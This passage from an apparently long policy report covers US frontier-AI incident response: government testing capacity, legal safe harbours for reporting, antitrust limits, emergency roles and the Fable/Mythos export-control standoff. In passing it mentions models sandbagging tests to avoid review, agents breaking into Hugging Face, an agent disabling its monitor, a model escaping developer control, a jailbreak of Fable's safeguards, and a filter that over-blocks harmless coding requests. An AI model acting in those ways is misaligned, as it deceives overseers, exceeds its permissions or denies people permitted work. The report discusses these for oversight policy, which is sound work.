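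Keeping the test questions secret makes some sense, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly and avoid review. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, but the White House had still not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Whether the testing can scale

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. No official staff figure is public. The Next Web put the number at fewer than 200 in May 2026, but the budget suggests it is much smaller. CNAS estimates that an employee would cost about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computers. For the staff to be larger, some employees would have to cost less, be on loan or be paid from another budget.

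The following calculation is an illustration of the workload, not an estimate of it. Suppose that each evaluation takes six people four weeks, or 24 person-weeks, and that a tester works 44 weeks a year. The number of testers needed then depends on how many developers there are and how often they release a version that needs testing:

| Developers | Versions per developer each year | Evaluations per year | Testers needed |
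|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 17 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 33 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 55 |

If CAISI divided its $10 million in the same proportions as the larger budget CNAS proposes for it, it would have about 17 employees, nine of them testers. They could complete 16 evaluations a year, just over half the number required in the first row. That is similar to CAISI's actual record of more than 40 evaluations between 2024 and May 2026, or roughly 17 to 30 a year, depending on when in 2024 the count began. But those evaluations may have varied greatly in depth, and they probably include tests of models already on the market, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which CAISI assessed in 2025.

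Annual totals also do not show whether enough testers are available when they are needed. Nine testers make one full team with three people left over, so they could not fully staff evaluations of two models released in the same month. An emergency that occupied all nine for two weeks would reduce the year's capacity by less than one evaluation, but it would take up almost half of the 30-day preview of whatever model they were testing at the time.

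Hiring more people is only part of the solution, because the need for testers grows with every new developer and release. If automation cut an evaluation from 24 person-weeks to eight, the same nine testers could do 49 evaluations a year. OpenAI proposes using AI in outside assessments and setting clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Both ideas would save work, but a threshold set too high could exempt a small update with a large effect from evaluation.

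Pay also affects who applies. In its 2025 budget request, NIST listed $164,000 as the highest salary in its AI evaluation work. In late 2025, OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team. Someone who can test a frontier model can usually also help build one, which pays even better.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. He had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November. In a crisis, a company may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an office whose leadership could soon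 change.

### The halt in publication

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the executive order into effect. They also had it take down the announcement of the May agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that testing continued internally. Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

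Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November AP reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. Officials can reasonably withhold some results, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. They can also use unpublished results as easily as published ones during an emergency.

Keeping these tests secret does more harm between emergencies than during them. Outside researchers can't check the tests for errors, and developers that did not take part can't learn from them. If the government announced in a crisis that a model was safe, the public would have little evidence of how good the government's testers were. A short public summary of what CAISSI tested and how serious the findings were would address much of this problem without helping an attacker.

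### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had described a plan to move three senior officials there, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

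Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The White House also promotes the industry and has disputes with some of its companies. If it announced that Anthropic's model was dangerous or a friendlier company's was safe, people would have reason to wonder whether the testers agreed.

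Supporters of the move reply that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Influence matters in a crisis because a test helps only if its result reaches the person deciding whether to shut a model down. CAISI's testers had little say in the decision on Mythos while they worked from the Commerce Department. The department also did not protect the centre from politics, since the White House removed Burns.

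There is a strong case for giving CAISSI's head direct access to the White House, but this does not require White House control over the centre's findings. The head could brief the White House while a law guaranteed that Congress received the same technical findings unedited. OpenAI wants Congress to make the centre permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. That would give the centre some of the same influence through a formal channel. The informal arrangement has no such protection, and the hoped-for money had not arrived by November.

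### Other ways to get a second opinion

A larger public body would be the most direct solution. CNAS proposes a budget of $59.2 million: $34.2 million for 100 employees, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The total is about 0.05 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024. The staff would include 55 experts and scientists, exactly enough to test ten versions a year from each of ten developers (the last row of the calculation above), with none to spare. The computing budget also looks small for testing agents on long tasks. But the money would make a large difference at the current level of demand, and the government could give the centre its own reserve for emergencies.

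Private auditors could add capacity sooner, and the signatories of the White House Accord have already agreed to hire them. An auditor that already knows a company's systems could help in the first hours of an incident. But the developer pays the auditor and can limit its access or replace it. Most auditors also lack the secret information needed to judge weapons risks.

In an interview that MeriTalk covered in October, Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. He said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. Verification would still require government testers, though fewer than if they ran every test themselves. OpenAI proposes that CAISSI certify the assessors and receive their findings, which seems better than having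 them report only to the board. An auditor would be more useful in a crisis if its contract let it answer officials' questions without first asking the developer.

Staff borrowed from AI companies would bring the scarcest skills, including knowledge of how frontier models fail. OpenAI recommends temporary tours of duty in government for experienced researchers, along with the flexible hiring rules that Congress allowed for its semiconductor programme. Some of these researchers could return to government at short notice after their tour ended. But an engineer on leave from one lab might have to judge that lab's model, or a rival's, while still owning shares in that lab. The government could bar them from both kinds of case, but because there are only a handful of major labs, this would rule out much of the work.

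CNAS also suggests using federally funded research centres, independent organisations that work for the government on long-term problems. These centres can see sensitive government data that ordinary contractors usually can't. Their staff would have fewer ties to the labs than borrowed engineers, but probably less recent experience of building frontier models.

Egan and colleagues also want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary access breaks down. They treat this as part of "situational awareness", the ability to see and understand new AI capabilities. One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden used it in a 2023 order to require reports from AI developers, and critics objected that he was stretching a defence law to cover peacetime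 regulation. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, and the law's main powers had lapsed when the CNAS report appeared. Officials would have to make sure those powers were in force before relying on them.

Their proposals for incident response include regular exercises with companies and a permanent AI Security Review Board to investigate serious incidents and near misses. The board would have full-time members and could compel companies to provide evidence. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the Microsoft breach and blamed "a cascade" of avoidable errors at the company. That board had part-time members and no subpoena power, and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. When it investigated Chinese intrusions at telecommunications companies, some firms became reluctant to share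 information.

Stronger powers would fix part of this, but such a board would still be too slow to advise officials during an emergency, since the Microsoft findings came out almost a year after the breach. It would mainly be useful for showing, after each incident, whether the developer's first account was right, so that officials know how far to trust that company next time.

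## Legal protection for companies that share information

The telecommunications firms that grew wary of the Cyber Safety Review Board had legal reasons, and frontier developers have much the same ones. A regulator or an opposing lawyer may later read whatever a company writes for the government. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use information a company shares in good faith to punish it. American companies have had one for cyber threats since 2015, but it covers the behaviour of AI models poorly and expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

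### What a report can cost a developer

In the invented incident of March 2027, an unreleased model breaks into a company that runs hospital appointments, and an engineer finds the transcript 19 days later. The developer could send CAISSI a full account that evening, including the transcript, details of the test, and a January email in which an employee warned that the test machines could reach the internet.

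The email could lead to a penalty. CAISI cannot fine anyone, but it could pass the report to the Federal Trade Commission as evidence that the company hid a known danger. Without the report, the commission might never have learned of the email.

Hospitals and patients could also use the account in a lawsuit. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a report to government is an obvious one to request. Early reports are especially risky for the developer because engineers write them before they know the cause. If the engineers first guessed that an employee had ignored a safety rule, the developer would have to explain that guess to a jury even if it turned out to be wrong. The developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to delay the report until the cause is certain, but officials want it within hours.

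Anyone can ask a federal agency for its documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, but they usually decide what to withhold when a request arrives, so a developer can't be sure when it reports that its information will stay confidential. California removed some of this doubt by exempting incident reports under SB 53 from its public-records law.

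The transcript might also show rivals how the company trains its agents. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing the secret without a promise of confidentiality could weaken the owner's later claim against someone who copied it.

If the developer also warns other labs, it runs a risk under antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A customer could claim that the companies used their safety talks to coordinate prices or release dates. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, so company lawyers take even a weak claim seriously.

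### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all of these risks for information about cyber threats. Lawyers often call it CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA. It covers the voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which are technical facts about an attack such as the flaw it exploits, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop one. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* explains that the law protects only qualifying information that companies share in the way it requires. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections, each of which has limits.

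| Risk | Protection under the 2015 Act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Limits how federal agencies may use the shared information | Agencies can still act on evidence they obtain elsewhere |
| Lawsuits | Protects companies from liability for sharing threat information and for monitoring their own systems | Victims can still sue over the attack itself |
| Public records | Exempts the shared information from federal, state, tribal and local disclosure laws | Other documents about the same incident may still be public |
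| Trade secrets | Sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege | A leak can still give rivals the information |
| Antitrust | Exempts companies that exchange threat information with each other | Agreements on prices, customers or output remain illegal |

Companies that watch their networks for intruders also see private communications. CNA notes that without the legal protection for monitoring, this could break rules on wiretapping and surveillance.

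*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that the Act overrides conflicting state law. The firm credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders, and information from that work reached 80 other countries. Some of this cooperation might have happened without the Act, and Wiley Rein advises companies that benefit from it.

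### Why a model's own conduct may fall outside

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat, roughly, as an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system or the data on it. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face, so the Act would probably cover information about the network addresses they used and the flaws they exploited. Officials would next ask about things such as the agents' instructions and whether earlier models had tried the same thing, and much of that information might not be covered.

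Anthropic's visa applications are a harder case because the model filled in a public form and the State Department found no compromise of its systems, so a lawyer could doubt that there was any cybersecurity threat. A test showing that a model can help someone design a virus is almost certainly outside the Act, because nobody has attacked a computer.

When companies share qualifying information with the federal government, the Act's protection from lawsuits applies mainly to information sent through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that sends the same information directly to CAISI may not be protected.

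This gap affects Gold Eagle, the government's clearing house for software flaws. In July 2026, industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wants Congress to go further and write comparable safe harbours for AI-related vulnerabilities (FDD, 2026). It expects Gold Eagle to need information about model behaviour as well as software flaws. The 2015 Act probably covers a report of a flaw that a model finds in hospital software, but it may not cover a report that the model then exploited the flaw without permission because of how its developer trained it.

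### Whether the Act will lapse

The Act's original ten-year term expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. After a second short lapse, Trump signed a retroactive extension on February 3 that ran to September 30. Another temporary spending law then extended it to December 11.

The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that by December 4, congressional negotiators were discussing another stopgap budget, which would last into late March, but had not agreed on one. Earlier extensions of the Act came in spending bills, so a new stopgap would probably include another extension, although Congress would have to write it in.

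The annual defence bill could renew the Act for longer. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Section 1706 of the House-passed version would keep the Act in force through 2035. It would also define AI in the Act and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep the section. As of early November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to proceed had failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has separately held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns.

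A definition of AI would not by itself bring a model's misconduct under the Act. Congress would have to add a category for it, perhaps using the definition of a control incident that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October.

It is unclear how much harm another lapse would do. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had only a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to renew the Act soon, or they may share cyber information mainly because they get something useful back. Either way, a safe harbour for AI incidents would probably not produce many more reports on its own.

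### What the Force asked agencies to do

On November 12, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force tried to reduce the fear of penalties without waiting for Congress. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials asked federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, and perhaps for longer. Bloomberg's source, an administration official who would not be named because the meeting was closed, said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious security incidents. The official added that the standards agencies use to decide when to act against a company after a cyber incident might be out of date and could deter companies from sharing important information.

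Geller describes relief for a different group in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. Geller reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, reasoning that organisations that recently "had reasonable protections in place" now faced a changed threat. CNA's account of the same meeting mentions options for critical infrastructure providers, which are also more likely to be victims of attacks than to be AI developers.

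In a case like the Hugging Face breach, relief under Geller's account would go to Hugging Face, which suffered the attack. Under Bloomberg's, it could also go to OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. A hospital that reports a break-in needs protection from regulators who might blame its defences, while a developer needs protection from regulators who might blame its model. Giving both the same relief would be hard to justify, because the hospital did not create the danger.

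Geller's account also fits better with the Force's earlier statements. In October its leaders told labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reported. Clayton told an interviewer that month that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Bloomberg described the November request as a shift away from threats of punishment, but if the relief is only for victims, the administration has not softened its position towards developers.

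Several other points about the request remain unknown:

- It is not clear which agencies the Force asked, or whether any of them agreed.
- The accounts do not explain whether the 12 months apply to the date of the attack or the date of the report.
- A company might have to report promptly to qualify, but nobody has described such a condition.
- None of the accounts suggests an exception for gross negligence.

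The request also has limits that better wording can't fix. A federal agency can choose not to bring a case, but it can't stop a patient from suing or a state attorney general from investigating. A new administration, or the same one after a bad incident, could also reverse that choice. A developer's lawyers would probably welcome the relief but still advise caution about what goes into a report.

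### When rival developers talk to each other

Developers often learn things that other labs need to know quickly. The four hacking-test incidents that Anthropic found all involved the same outside test builder, and the same fault could have affected another customer's tests. Sharing this kind of information carries little antitrust risk. The risk grows when companies exchange the capabilities and release dates of unreleased models, because a rival could use them to time its own launch. The risk is greatest when companies agree to delay a product, because that limits what customers can buy.

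*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists useful forms of cooperation from both ends of this range. Labs could tell each other about incidents and near misses, test each other's models, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Restrictions on output are also the first antitrust problem Felstead examines. Until 2024, companies could look to joint guidelines in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers. That year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Felstead argues for reform on the grounds that fear of an antitrust case can discourage useful cooperation even if the company would win.

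Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum carries less legal risk. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, although Felstead found very few public details of how it works. An intermediary can remove commercial details before passing information on, but it can also slow the exchange. Felstead thinks direct relationships between labs allow binding commitments and closer technical work. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together directly in 2025, when they evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise.

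In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as companies that help each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had quickly endorsed it.

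On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The suit is about a slowdown, so it doesn't show that warning a rival about an escaped agent is illegal. Public agreement with an essay is also much weaker evidence of collusion than a signed promise to delay a model. But the suit gives lawyers a concrete reason to keep competitors' staff apart, including the engineers who would need to talk during an emergency.

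Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reported that their proposal had become part of an annual defence bill. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce asked in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

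Guidance would be quicker than a new law, and regulators could revise it as they learned more. But it would not bind private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers, so a developer that relied on it could still face years in court. The 2015 Act already exempts companies that exchange cyber threat information, and it seems reasonable to extend that exemption to a short list of other dangers. An exemption for joint slowdowns would be much riskier, because the largest labs could use it to protect their lead or raise prices. The Banks and Schiff proposal, as Claims Journal describes it, covers only information sharing.

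### A defence under the Defense Production Act

Joint action in an emergency could get legal cover from the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to demand reports from developers. Section 708 allows companies to make "voluntary agreements" with government approval. The process has four main steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. The law counts the protection of critical infrastructure as part of national defence.
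2. Companies and officials draft the agreement in meetings that a government official chairs. The competition authorities can follow the work.
3. The responsible official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The companies carry out the agreement. If someone sues them under antitrust law for doing so, they can raise it as a defence.

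The companies can still face a lawsuit, and they have to prove that they stayed within the agreement. The defence fails if their purpose was to break antitrust law. Section 708 also provides a defence against breach-of-contract claims when emergency action under such an agreement was the main cause of the breach. That would help a developer that had to cut off paying customers to contain a model.

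The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 of the Defense Production Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods. The agreement took months to come into effect, which would be too slow for responding to an AI agent spreading through hospitals. Developers and officials would need to approve a standing agreement in advance, listing the actions it covers, such as blocking the same accounts or suspending the same dangerous function. Section 708 has no expiry date, so it stayed in force when the Act's main powers lapsed in 2025. It would not protect the contents of an incident report from regulators or victims.

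### When confidentiality helped in other industries

Other industries have had decades to learn whom people will trust with incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It distinguishes systems for learning, which try to prevent accidents, from systems for accountability, which hold someone responsible for them. Systems that do both are rare because the two goals usually require opposite designs. For example, a voluntary system run by a regulator will get few candid reports if people expect the regulator to fine them.

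American aviation provides a good example of protection for people who report safety problems. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting confidential safety reports, but pilots were wary of confiding in the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except when they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally can also avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days, subject to some conditions.

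Confidentiality works well here because the pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake that caused no harm. The FAA would not learn of most such mistakes if it punished pilots who reported them, so it gives up few enforcement cases by promising leniency. Near misses at AI labs are similar. If an agent disables its monitor during an internal test and an engineer stops it, nobody outside the company will find out unless the company tells them.

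Offering companies legal protection in exchange for information is a worse bargain for the public when the harm has already happened and others can see it. In the United States, for example, reports of pesticide injuries come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and hospitals. Wei and Heim favour similarly broad reporting for AI because different people may hold different pieces of the evidence. They cite a study's estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 per cent. Hospitals and cloud companies could similarly report AI incidents, and the government could act on their reports without breaking a promise to the developer.

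Wei and Heim also distinguish confidential systems, in which the recipient knows who sent a report, from anonymous ones. A confidential channel seems the better choice, because anonymity would be hard to preserve among about five leading American labs, where a description of an unusual model might identify its maker. Anonymity would also prevent officials from asking questions during an emergency.

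CAISI could run that channel, but developers would need a legal guarantee that it would not pass their reports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for use against them. Developers would still report serious incidents to a body that can enforce the law, within the applicable deadlines.

The comparison with other industries has some weaknesses. Wei and Heim leave out security incidents, such as stolen models, and do not discuss emergencies. The pilots' bargain also protects individuals who mainly fear losing a licence. A frontier developer may be more afraid of a large lawsuit, which no promise from a regulator can prevent.

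### Protecting the report without excusing the conduct

A company that no longer fears penalties or lawsuits may spend less on preventing accidents, and its victims may have nobody to compensate them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, makes a related objection in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published the day after the Force's November meeting. He objects to a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit both large technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. He considers this dangerous when AI is already finding software flaws much faster than before. The objection would also apply to the Force's request if agencies excused careless developers along with the victims of their models.

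A safe harbour can avoid much of this by protecting a company's report while leaving the company responsible for its actions. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting major cyber incidents, works this way. Courts may not admit a report as evidence, and plaintiffs may not demand it or drafts written solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still demand the logs, emails and other records the company would have had anyway. In the hospital case, a patient's lawyer could not show the jury the developer's report to CAISSI but could obtain the January email and the model's transcript.

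A victim has to know whom to sue, so legal protection should depend on the developer also warning the organisations that its model harmed. It should also depend on how quickly the developer reports, since waiting two months deprives others of much of the benefit. A late or misleading report could lose its protection, as could one that covers up deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Officials would still need to be free to use any report to stop an attack in progress, even if they could not use it to impose a fine.

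It is harder to keep reports from leading to penalties. CIRCIA bars regulators from acting against a company solely on the basis of its report, but they can still build a case from other evidence. Otherwise, a company could shield itself from the consequences of a known danger by reporting it first, and victims' rights would mean little. But an agency that has read the report knows which emails to ask for, and the company may find it hard to prove that the agency would not have found them without it. Giving enforcement to separate staff with no access to the reports would make the protection more believable, but those staff would have to investigate without facts that their colleagues already have.

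## Who decides and acts in an emergency

After officials verify an incident report, someone has to decide what to do about the model. No AI-specific US law authorizes a federal official to pause a model or shut it down. When the government wanted two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, it used export law, which let it control who used the models but not how they behaved.

### What to settle beforehand

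*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a lab's new model speeds up AI research until the lab loses control of it. Some employees see the danger but don't know whom to contact in government, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Most of the paper's remedies are simple. They include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, a permanent unit that alerts national security officials, written plans with triggers, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies.

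Each type of emergency needs a lead agency, which runs the response and receives the first call. The table gives one possible division for the United States. The leads and thresholds are illustrations, not current policy.

| Emergency | Possible lead | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack using a frontier model | CISA, with the NSA tracing the attacker | Essential services fail in two sectors, such as hospitals and banks |
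| Model outside its developer's control | Department of Homeland Security, advised by the Commerce Department's testing centre | A copy is running on a machine that the developer cannot switch off |
| Stolen weights | FBI | A complete copy has probably left the developer's network |
| Dangerous biological capability | Department of Health and Human Services, advised by the Commerce Department's testing centre | Outside testers confirm that the model gets novices past a step that normally stops them |
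| Serious flaw in widely used software | Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws | Attackers could use the flaw remotely against essential services |

An emergency can change type within hours, for example when thieves use stolen model weights to attack a power grid. The agency that first took charge should stay in charge until it formally hands over to another. Otherwise, each agency may assume that the other is acting.

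Thresholds work best at two levels. A low one should trigger a phone call, since a false alarm takes up only an hour of a few people's time. A much higher one should apply to orders, such as a shutdown, because a mistaken one can cut off millions of users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for one type of event, jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. Officials could use it to decide when to act, but someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

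Contact lists should name a post and at least two deputies. Anthropic has promised a team that will watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and government needs an equivalent. Both sides also need a way to talk if an attacker is inside the phone network, such as satellite phones, with the numbers kept on paper and a code to prove who is calling. Chatham House, a British policy institute, wants emergency channels to include energy and telecommunications companies. It also recommends lines between governments modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A US–China line for AI incidents would be the closest counterpart.

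Finally, governments and developers should list the actions each can take, who may approve each one, and the damage it could do. A developer can block accounts, disable a function, cut off all users, pause training, preserve logs and weights, or lend engineers to the government. Pausing a training run mostly costs money, because the company can save its progress and resume later. Cutting off a released model can disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on it. Developers should preserve evidence before any shutdown that might erase it. Governments can warn possible victims, say publicly who is responsible, ask a company to act or, where the law allows, order it to.

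### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares how David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Anthropic described a problem with the company's model. Sacks described a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, while Anthropic described a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

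At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

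Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's report together over the next two weeks. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos to a group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department dropped the export controls on June 30, ending what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff, and Fable returned the next day.

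The government obtained a new filter and several other commitments from Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised early access to important new models, computing power for government tests, and staff to work alongside the testers. A two-way partnership needs many of these commitments, but Anthropic made them while its best models were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) concludes that Commerce "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols.

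Officials had reason to hurry because a company they trusted had shown them a way past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without those safeguards. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, before officials imposed the ban, the government's own testers could have given them reason to doubt it was needed.

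Critics also objected to the order's breadth and secrecy. Commerce normally uses such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, often in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The article describes this order's breadth as unprecedented and Commerce's reason for choosing only Anthropic as unclear. It argues that Commerce should publish the threat, the steps that would end the ban, and whether other models had the same weakness. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a group of security experts who urged the administration to reverse the ban. According to Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the ban also alarmed foreign governments that rely on American AI.

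### What existing US law can compel

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot fits this definition. Giving someone the model's weights probably would, but a Fable user sends a prompt and sees only the answer. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. Commerce's best reply is that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay answers that people can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the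 version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal theory at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

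Even if its legal basis were firm, an order under export law would be a poor way to halt a model in an emergency. A developer that could verify nationality could comply while still serving American criminals, and its American engineers could keep training the model. Two other laws might help, but both have large gaps.

| Law | What it could compel | What it could not compel |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | A licence before foreigners receive a model's weights, and perhaps before they use the model | An end to use by Americans, or to training by American staff |
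| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, for example for computing power, and answers to requests for information | Work by individual engineers, since it excludes employment contracts; it also has no clear power to shut down a product |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A block on dealings in which foreigners have an interest | An end to purely domestic activity, or to trade in "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |

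The main powers of the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025. The emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, so they would work much better against a foreign company selling access to stolen weights than against an American model that escaped from an American lab.

### Representative Lieu's kill switch bill

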